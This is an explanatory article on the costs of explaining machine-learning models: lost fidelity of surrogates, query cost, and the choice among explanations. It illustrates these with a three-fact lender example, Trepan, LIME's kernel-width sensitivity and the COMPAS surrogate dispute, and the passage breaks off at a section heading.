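# The cost of explaining a machine-learning model: lost fidelity, computing time and the choice of one explanation among many

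## What it means to explain a model, and what is paid for it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule derived from examples rather than written by a programmer. A bank's model takes in a loan application and returns a decision, and a language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Explaining a model means telling people, in terms they can follow, why it returns what it returns. Researchers call the field explainable AI or interpretability. Most of its methods pair the model with something simpler, such as a small decision tree, a list of weighted inputs or a sparse copy of a network's inner layers. These are readable because they leave a lot out, and most of the drawbacks of explanation stem from that omission.

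### Black boxes, and why people want them explained

A model that people cannot read is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Deep neural networks are black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is one because its owner does not publish it. Publication would make a secret model readable if the model is simple, but it would do very little to make a deep network understandable.

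Not every black-box model needs to be explained. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that any black box will do if nobody will act on whether a picture contains a cat. People ask for explanations when the output has consequences, and they ask for different reasons.

Engineers want explanations so that they can find a model's faults. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of its test posts right. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the Atheism group. On new web pages about the two subjects, the classifier scored 57.3%, little better than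 chance.

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a faulty image classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw which patches of each picture drove the prediction, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was a small experiment with a deliberately flawed model, so it doesn't show how often explanations catch faults that nobody planted. It does show that an explanation provides knowledge about the classifier, not about wolves.

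Auditors want to know whether a model treats some groups worse than others. Guidotti and colleagues recount the case of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a program that screened applicants in the 1970s and 1980s lowered the chances of women and of applicants from ethnic minorities. The program did not use ethnicity directly, but it used surnames and places of birth, which indicated ethnicity.

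People affected by a model's decisions have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. People often have grounds to contest a decision. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three big American credit bureaus.

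Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that it had ruled that people do have this right. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the assessment and how they were used, and that handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. So even when a model is fully disclosed, somebody still has to produce a simpler account of it.

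### Reading a model and explaining one after training

Some models need no separate explanation. According to Guidotti and colleagues, researchers generally accept decision trees (a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction), if-then rules and linear models (a weighted sum of the inputs) as interpretable. For these, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

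Whether a model is interpretable depends on its size and its reader as well as its form. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no user can understand a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about deep decision trees.

Post-hoc explanation means building a second object to stand in for a black-box model after it has been trained. Lundberg and Lee define this object as any interpretable approximation of the original model. The main problem is that an approximation can differ from the original, which is why Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this objection to the newest tools, including the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite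 a model's internal activations as a combination of a few learned features. The rewritten activations differ somewhat from the real ones, so the features describe the model's activations only approximately.

The alternative is to make the model readable from the start, which researchers have also tried with language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained with an extra layer of human-readable concepts just before the output. The score of each candidate word breaks down exactly into contributions from that layer, with nothing fitted afterwards. Part of the layer has no human label, so the breakdown is not yet fully readable.

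### The main kinds of explanation

An outsider who cannot inspect an email provider's spam filter could still run ten thousand messages through it, record the verdicts, and fit a decision tree with four questions to them. The tree is a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to the predictions of a black box to explain it. Because the tree is fitted to the filter's verdicts and not to which messages really were spam, a good surrogate also copies the filter's mistakes.

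*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate or other explanation reproduces the model's own outputs. If the tree and the filter agree on 95 messages out of 100, the tree's fidelity is 95%, however many of those messages the filter got wrong. Accuracy is agreement with the true answers. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both for trees extracted from neural networks. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree matched the true answers more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was supposed to explain (85.7%).

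A *global explanation* covers the whole model, as the four-question tree does for the spam filter. A *local explanation* covers one prediction, which is enough for someone who wants to know why a job offer landed in the spam folder. A narrower scope makes the model easier to explain. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that a surrogate for a small region can match the black box more closely than a global surrogate of the same complexity, but it may be wrong about the next message.

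A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it, each with a weight, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods of this kind share one form:

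g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if absent, φᵢ is the share of feature i, and φ₀ is the output with every feature absent. The methods calculate the shares differently. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be revealed.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. Such a statement can be exactly true, and it doesn't require approximating the model's internal workings. It is also very incomplete, since a longer credit history might have worked equally well and the applicant would not be told. Wachter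 and colleagues accept this, and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one.

### From rule extraction to language models

Researchers were already trying to explain neural networks in the early 1990s, when Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* reduced a network with 3,000 links to a page of rules about DNA. The paper noted that an exhaustive search for such rules was computationally infeasible. A few years later Craven and Shavlik developed Trepan, an algorithm that ignored the links and only queried the network, so it would have worked on any other opaque model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same idea to single predictions with LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, and SHAP followed in 2017. Other researchers studied the inside of the networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*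 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces that work from pictures of what image networks respond to (2014), through small classifiers that test what information a layer holds (mostly 2016 to 2019), to the search for *circuits*, parts of a network that reproduce one of its behaviours on their own. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models with billions of parameters. Two of the large industrial teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from decomposing networks completely towards safety work that should produce results within 18 months.

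### A lender with eight kinds of applicant

Real models are too large to check an explanation against by hand, so a small example helps. Suppose a lender checks whether each applicant has a steady income, has savings and lives in a favoured postcode. It approves anyone who meets at least two of these three conditions. Suppose also that all eight combinations are equally common.

| Steady income | Savings | Favoured postcode | Decision |
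|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The lender approves half of its applicants, and swapping any two of the three facts leaves the rule unchanged. Assuming that all rows are equally common is unrealistic, because people with steady incomes tend to have savings, but it reduces most of the arithmetic to counting rows.

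The rule is less artificial than it looks. Towell and Shavlik describe a neural-network unit with seven inputs that switches on when their weighted sum passes 10.9. Three inputs have weights of about 6.1 and the other four have weights of about 1.1. Any two of the heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which passes the threshold, while one heavy input and all four light ones reach only 10.5. The unit therefore computes "at least two of these three", as the lender does, and the four light inputs never affect the result.

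The example includes a postcode because an applicant can save money more easily than move house, and because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Guidotti and colleagues mention that in 2016 the software that chose areas for Amazon's free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, although nobody had intended this.

The lender's model is interpretable to anyone who can see the table, so it needs no explanation. It becomes a black box if the lender keeps the rule secret and outsiders can only submit applications and see the results.

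### The three costs

That outsider faces three problems in explaining the model: lost fidelity, computing time and the choice among explanations. If the outsider has room for only one fact and says "this lender approves people with a steady income", fidelity is lost for each of the eight kinds of applicant that the statement gets wrong. Working out each fact's proper share in one refusal takes test applications, and the number needed can grow when the form has thirty questions instead of three. Several different explanations of the same prediction may also meet the same standard, which is known as explanation multiplicity, and the finished explanation can hide the choice among them. For example, if an applicant with savings, no steady income and the wrong postcode asks what would have changed the decision, there might be several equally small changes, and someone has to pick the one that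 goes in the letter.

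## The gap between a simple surrogate and the model it explains

To explain the secret lender as a whole, an outsider can fit a global surrogate to its decisions. The surrogate's decisions will usually differ from the lender's on some applications. How often they differ depends on the surrogate's form, which applications the outsider sends, and how the outsider measures the difference.

### Making a global surrogate

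The builder of a surrogate chooses a sample of inputs, which can be the black box's own training data, other real cases or invented ones, then runs them through the black box and records its outputs. The builder fits a small tree or a linear model to those outputs instead of to the true answers, then compares the surrogate with the black box on held-out inputs, which were not used in the fitting. Without that comparison, a large tree could score perfectly by memorising its sample.

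*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, uses only a few lines of Python to train a neural network, have it label its own training data, and fit a decision tree of at most three levels to those labels.

The approach goes back to Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. Its main advantage over ordinary tree-building is that it can get more data. Each question in a tree divides the cases, so an ordinary algorithm has very few left when it chooses the questions near the bottom. Trepan used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. When the training data ran short, it generated new cases and used the network to label them.

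Trepan also extends the tree where it can gain the most fidelity. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network still disagree. It therefore extends a branch with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement (0.04) before one with 5% of the cases and 50% disagreement (0.025).

Craven and Shavlik allowed each tree at most 15 questions. The trees also matched their networks on 95.9% of congressional voting records and on 92.4% of examples in a harder DNA task, which was to find the regions that code for proteins. For that task the average tree had 10 questions, while a standard algorithm that learned directly from the data built trees with 155.

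In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model with only a calculator and query access built surrogates of 32 clinical risk models, typically in about 16 minutes each. Measured by R² (explained below), its surrogates were more faithful than a comparison analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. They were least faithful for neural networks, but even there the lowest average R² for any model was 0.923. The researchers had expected the tree models to be the hardest to describe.

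### Three measures of fidelity

Let f(x) be the black box's output for input x, s(x) the surrogate's output, and n the number of held-out inputs. For yes-or-no decisions the usual measure is label agreement:

agreement = (number of inputs for which s(x) = f(x)) / n

When the outputs are numbers, such as risk scores, the two will almost never agree exactly, so what matters is the size of the misses. One measure of this is the root mean squared error, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses to score surrogates:

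RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (f(x) − s(x))² ]

It gives a typical miss in the units of the output. R² compares the misses with how much the black box's outputs vary in the first place:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − s(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the black box's average output. An R² of 1 means the surrogate copies the black box perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always predicting f̄, and a negative value means it does worse.

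Label agreement has no such zero point. If a lender refuses 90% of its applicants, a surrogate that predicts refusal for everyone has a fidelity of 90% but explains nothing. An agreement figure means little without the score of the best constant answer for comparison.

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, fitted three-level trees to four models trained on the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records for predicting who has a high income. The trees' agreement with the models ranged from 85.6% for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) to 89.5% for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which a person can often read directly, yet the tree still disagreed with it on about one case in ten. Low fidelity therefore doesn't prove that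 a model is complicated, because the surrogate may be poorly suited to the kind of rule the model uses.

### Scoring surrogates of the lender

The lender approves anyone with at least two of the three facts, and all eight combinations are again equally common. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income" agrees with the lender on six of the eight. It wrongly approves the applicant who has only an income and refuses the one who has savings and the postcode but no income. Because the lender treats the three facts alike, a rule based on savings alone or postcode alone also agrees with it on six.

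Adding a second fact doesn't help. A rule that uses only income and savings can get four applicants right, because those with both are always approved and those with neither are always refused. The other four have exactly one of the two, and their outcome depends on their postcode. The rule doesn't use postcode, so it gets two of these four right whatever it predicts, and its best total is again six. With all three facts, a tree can match the lender completely using five questions. Trepan could do it with one, because it allows questions of the form "at least two of these three".

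A linear surrogate gives a different picture. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and each fact counts as 1 when present, the linear model with the smallest squared error is:

s = −1/4 + 1/2 (income) + 1/2 (savings) + 1/2 (postcode)

The outsider's model gives −1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4 for applicants with zero, one, two and three of the facts, while the lender's decisions are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by exactly 1/4, so the RMSE is 0.25. The lender's decisions have a variance of 1/4, so R² is 1 − (1/16)/(1/4) = 0.75. But if the outsider reads any value above 1/2 as an approval, the model reproduces all eight decisions.

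| Facts used | Best label agreement of any rule | R² of best linear model | RMSE of best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| one | 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| two | 75% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| three | 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Adding the second fact to the linear model doesn't improve label agreement, but it raises R² as much as adding the first or the third. With two facts, the model gives exactly 1/2 to an applicant who has an income but no savings, or savings but no income. That score correctly shows that both labels are equally likely, which improves R² but doesn't help the model choose the right label.

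Fidelity also depends on who applies. Suppose that income and savings go together for 90% of applicants, and that the postcode is still a coin toss. The income rule can now go wrong only for the other 10%, and does so for half of them, so its fidelity rises from 75% to 95% although neither the rule nor the lender has changed. Trepan raises the same issue because it invents cases by drawing each feature's value separately, which ignores how features go together in real records. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test cases, so the invented cases affect how the surrogate is fitted but not how its fidelity is measured.

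### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the design of a surrogate as a single sum to minimise, which amounts to:

loss of fidelity + λ × complexity

The number λ sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for a simpler surrogate. If the lender's loss is the share of wrong decisions and complexity is the number of facts used, the best surrogate uses three facts when λ is below 1/8, one when λ is between 1/8 and 1/4, and none when λ is above 1/4. Using two facts is never best. The data don't determine λ, so the builder has to decide how much complexity the reader can handle.

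Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, coverage, the part of the input space where the surrogate is supposed to hold. In a toy example, a tree with five levels and seven end points matched a black box on 92% of inputs across the whole input space. A smaller tree could match it equally well over a smaller region.

The lender example shows the same trade-off between coverage and simplicity. For applicants from the favoured postcode, who make up half the total, the rule "approve anyone with an income or savings" matches the model exactly and uses only two facts. For applicants who have both an income and savings, or neither, the income rule alone matches it exactly. But each of these surrogates leaves the other half of the applicants without an explanation. At the extreme, a surrogate covers only applicants very similar to one particular applicant.

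In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) let the user set how faithful each rule must be, how many cases it must cover and how long it may be. They chose rules over a single decision tree because a tree often has to grow deep to match a complex model, which makes it hard to understand.

A more complex surrogate is not reliably more faithful on larger problems either. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of simplifying a forest of 500 trees, on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulations, and none was best at everything. One method uses the forest's most typical tree as the explanation. In one simulation that tree contained 671 decisions, yet its predictions were further from the forest's than those of any other method.

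SLIM, which builds a small tree and puts a separate linear model at each end point, gave the closest match on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. The reader has to take in the coefficients of all those linear models as well as the tree's splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that counting only the splits, which makes SLIM look simple, leaves out the coefficients.

### How much error an explanation can carry

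Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People who cannot tell which cases belong to that 10% cannot trust the explanation and therefore, in Rudin's view, cannot trust the black box either.

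Perfect surrogates do exist, but they mostly support Rudin's point. The linear model with a cut-off at 1/2 copies the lender's secret program exactly, so an outsider who has it no longer needs the program. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a more general result from 2020, in which Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn any random forest, or similar collection of trees, into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. That tree may still be far too big to read, so it can match the original perfectly without explaining it. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

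The second half of Rudin's argument assumes that nobody knows where the errors are, but sometimes people do. The income rule agrees with the lender only 75% of the time, but it is always right about applicants whose income and savings go together and no better than a coin toss for the rest. An outsider can make the rule useful by publishing it with that warning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends stating the share of cases in which the fit is acceptable and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

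Whether a flagged error is tolerable depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator who wants a rough picture of the lender's policy can use a surrogate that is right about most applicants. A refused applicant with savings and no income learns nothing from it, even if its average fidelity is high. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest when one person's case depends on the explanation, and it is a good reason never to publish an average fidelity on its own. But it doesn't show that a partial account is useless when the builder has looked for the errors. That search takes further queries and can still miss rare kinds of cases.

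### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can give the same outputs as a model while using completely different features. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the American data that Rudin has studied, a surrogate that uses race could match such a model fairly well. A defendant would then be told, falsely, that the model predicts an arrest because the defendant is Black.

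Rudin thinks that ProPublica, an American news organisation, made this mistake about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. ProPublica reported in 2016 that race is not among the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one medium or high risk. The inputs were race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

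The coefficient for being Black was 0.477. The regression's baseline defendant is a white man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9%, compared with 25.9% for an otherwise identical Black man. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison.

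Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Its documentation describes a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight. For people with a single arrest and no other risk factors, only age should matter, so their scores plotted against age should form a straight line. Instead, the line flattens with age, with each extra year lowering the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

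Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the RMSE only from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees. For every model that used race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate. A well-fitting model that uses race therefore does not prove that COMPAS uses race.

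It does not prove the opposite either. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use, much of the score remained unexplained, and they acknowledge that only the makers of COMPAS could verify their account. The number of inputs is also disputed. Rudin and colleagues write that COMPAS is based on 137 variables, but equivant, the company behind it, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier study, that most of the 137 play no part in the risk score. Part of Rudin and colleagues' criticism of ProPublica also seems too strong. They fault it for assuming that the score is linear in age, but ProPublica's published table divides age into three brackets, which is coarse but does not assume linearity.

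ProPublica was also testing for racial disparities rather than trying to recover the formula, and its best-known finding doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model using only age would look equally unfair by that standard. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder that has much in common with Rudin's side of the dispute, goes further and rejects ProPublica's statistics as faulty. Rudin is right on the narrower question of explanation, because the regression describes who gets high scores, not how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

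Outsiders who can query the black box freely can test for this problem. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes measures of *internal fidelity*, which compare the reasons behind the outputs as well as the outputs. One measure computes feature attributions, such as SHAP values, for the surrogate and the black box on the same inputs, and counts how many of the top features they share. Another compares their counterfactuals. For example, the lender and the income rule both refuse an applicant who has none of the lender's three facts, so their labels agree. But a steady income would be enough to win this applicant approval under the income rule, while the real lender would still refuse. A weakness of these measures is that attributions are themselves simplified accounts, so they can be misleading about either model.

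Mairhöfer and colleagues had access to the structure of their forests, so they could directly compare the variables used by each surrogate and its forest. Surrogates that were similar to the forest in their predictions often differed from it in their variables, and vice versa. In a simulation where the outcome followed an exclusive-or rule, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used rather different variables. In two other simulations, the method whose variables were most similar to the forest's matched its predictions worst. The features in a surrogate can also depend on which data happen to be sampled. When Munoz and colleagues refitted their three-level trees to resampled versions of the Adult data, the original and refitted trees shared on average only 19% to 32% of their combined features.

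### Close to the model, further from the truth

A surrogate can also have high fidelity and miss what made the model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how nearly linear a neural network is with a *linearity score*, λ(f). This is the R² between the network and the linear surrogate that fits it best, and has nothing to do with the λ used above to weigh complexity:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − s(x))²] / Var(f(x))

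As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x·sin(x) with added noise. The network learned the curve well (R² of 0.98 against the true values), and its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a function that no straight line can fit.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had a fidelity score of 0.92, so it reproduced most of the network's behaviour. The network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The 8% of the network's behaviour that the surrogate left out included whatever made the network better than a plain linear model.

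The surrogate predictably did worse than the directly trained model, because least-squares fitting already finds the best linear predictor for the data it is given. The size of the gap is harder to believe. If all the fits were exact and scored on the same data, these figures would imply that adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap probably comes from the particular sample or from the fitting.

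Other kinds of surrogate can beat models trained directly on the data. In all four of Craven and Shavlik's tests, Trepan's trees predicted the true answers better than trees from a standard algorithm. On heart disease, Trepan's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the standard trees. Trepan probably did better because it had extra cases to learn from.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes to predict Californian house prices, then applied it to the richest and poorest tenths. In the poorest districts the linearity score fell to 0.29, a clear sign that the surrogate no longer described the network. The score was about 0.65 in both the middle and richest districts, but it was no guide to whether the surrogate or the network would predict prices better. The surrogate's price errors were much larger than the network's in the middle group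 (an RMSE of about 0.72 against 0.52) and smaller in the richest group (0.84 against 0.93).

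## Surrogates for a single prediction and the choice of neighbourhood

A local surrogate only has to match the model on inputs similar to one person's, and *local fidelity* is how closely it does so. Ribeiro and colleagues treat local fidelity as the minimum for a meaningful explanation. But someone has to decide which inputs count as similar, and that decision can change the explanation completely.

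### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose a spam filter gives a message of forty different words a spam probability of 0.9. LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues that fits a small linear model around one input, explains this prediction in five steps.

1. It describes the message with forty switches, one for each word, all of them on. The filter itself may use something much less readable, such as long lists of numbers that encode the words. For a photograph, each switch stands for a patch of similar pixels.
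2. It makes thousands of altered copies by turning off random sets of switches, which deletes those words (or greys out those patches).
3. It runs every copy through the filter and records the spam probability. Each copy costs one query to the model.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy that lacks two words counts for more than one that lacks thirty.
5. It selects K words, where K is a number the user can handle, and fits a weighted linear model to them.

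The K coefficients are the explanation. If "prize" gets a coefficient of 0.3, then deleting it from this message or a similar one should lower the spam probability by about 0.3. In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In this formula, x is the input to explain, f is the black box, G is the set of linear models, g is one model in G, and ξ(x) is the model selected as the explanation. The sum runs over the altered copies of x. Each copy is written as z in the form the black box takes as input, and as z′ when it is represented by its list of switches. D measures distance, and πₓ(z) is the weight of a copy, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the copy gets further from x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which is zero if g uses at most K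 features and infinite otherwise.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. LIME therefore chooses K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those features by least squares.

Tables of numbers need a different step 2, because an applicant's age can't be deleted. Published accounts differ on how LIME handles this step. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes samples from a bell curve centred on the applicant. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the data, as Trepan did.

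Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME found over 90% of the words the models used. The test suits LIME rather well, because deleting words is a natural way to alter a review and the score measured only whether LIME found the right words, not whether its coefficients were correct.

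They also describe two kinds of failure. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain it. And if a model curves strongly even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful there. They suggest handling the second problem by measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. That is worth doing, but a good fit can be misleading even for a very simple curve.

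### A good fit in the wrong window

Take the model f(x) = x³ and explain its output at x = 0, where the curve is flat and the true slope is 0. Draw the samples evenly from −h to h and weight them equally. The least-squares line has the slope

average of x·x³ / average of x² = (h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 3h²/5

and its R² is (h⁴/5)² / ((h²/3)(h⁶/7)) = 21/25 = 0.84. The h cancels out, so the fit is equally good in every window.

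| Half-width h | Slope of best line | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Someone who used h = 2 would report that the output rises by 2.4 for each unit of x, while someone who used h = 0.5 would report a rise of 0.15. Both lines would account for 84% of the variation in their windows. R² measures how well a line fits within its window, so it cannot be used to judge whether that window is right for the question.

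Researchers still use R² to judge LIME explanations, although it doesn't show whether the window was well chosen. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages LIME's local R² over its test cases and takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. This holds within the window LIME used, but a window four times as wide might have given coefficients sixteen times as large with the same R².

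The RMSE does change with h, but we can't use it to choose h either. It is always lowest in the narrowest window, because any smooth curve is nearly straight within a small enough window, and the narrowest window is often useless. A random forest's output, for example, changes in steps, so in a small enough window it is almost always flat and every feature gets a slope of zero.

The lender that approves anyone with at least two of three facts presents the same problem. Suppose an approved applicant has all three and asks how much each one counted. An outsider queries all eight combinations once, takes the number of missing facts as the distance D, and fits LIME's weighted linear model. By symmetry the three facts get equal coefficients, and these depend on the kernel width:

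| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of each fact |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| no weighting | 0.50 |

The narrow answer is correct in one sense, since this applicant could lose any one fact and still get the loan. The wide answer is the global linear model from the previous section, which describes the lender's policy fairly well. An applicant worried about losing a job needs the narrow answer, and a regulator probably needs the wide one. The outsider can't work out from LIME's formula or the data which of them is asking.

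Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six methods that explain single predictions with surrogates, and found no agreement on what "local" means. LIME samples around the input being explained. GSLS first finds the nearest input with a different label, then samples uniformly in a ball around it. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, to find inputs with the same label and inputs with a different one. PALEX swaps some of the input's values for values from the data. On the same toy problem these methods sampled very different regions, so their explanations can also differ on which features matter. Poyiadzi and colleagues complain that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem. Newer proposals include *ABLE* (2025), which builds its neighbourhood from adversarial pairs of inputs.

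### When repeated runs give different answers

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree split the data into six regions using the first three of eight features, and a different simple rule based on three features set the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point in each region, and ran LIME 100 times on each point with K = 3.

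The selected features varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also favoured the features that separate the regions over those that determine the label within them. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the sampling distance by a factor of ten for one point, LIME picked out the three features of the local rule.

The random variation and the preference for the wrong features have different remedies. Taking more samples reduces the variation, and several later studies estimated how many LIME needs. But more samples only make the answer more precise for the same neighbourhood, so LIME would still have missed the local rule. The features it did find matter to anyone who might cross into another region, so they were a reasonable answer to a wider question than the one Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

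Shrinking the neighbourhood increases the random variation in LIME's explanations. LIME draws samples over a broad area and then reduces the weight of the distant ones, so with a narrow kernel only a few samples have much influence. *GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME's samples for images generally lie far from the image being explained, which leaves the fit poor even after weighting. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, warns against treating LIME's problems with locality, fidelity and stability as independent.

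Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit records with 20 features and computed LIME coefficients twice, halving the kernel width the second time. Both widths were reasonable, but a fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so some features that counted in an applicant's favour at one width counted against the applicant at the other.

Stable explanations can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age. They called these explanations trustworthy and thought COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But LIME was explaining the random forest. Like ProPublica's regression, the forest may use race even if COMPAS does not, and running LIME repeatedly cannot rule that out.

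### Surrogates that bend

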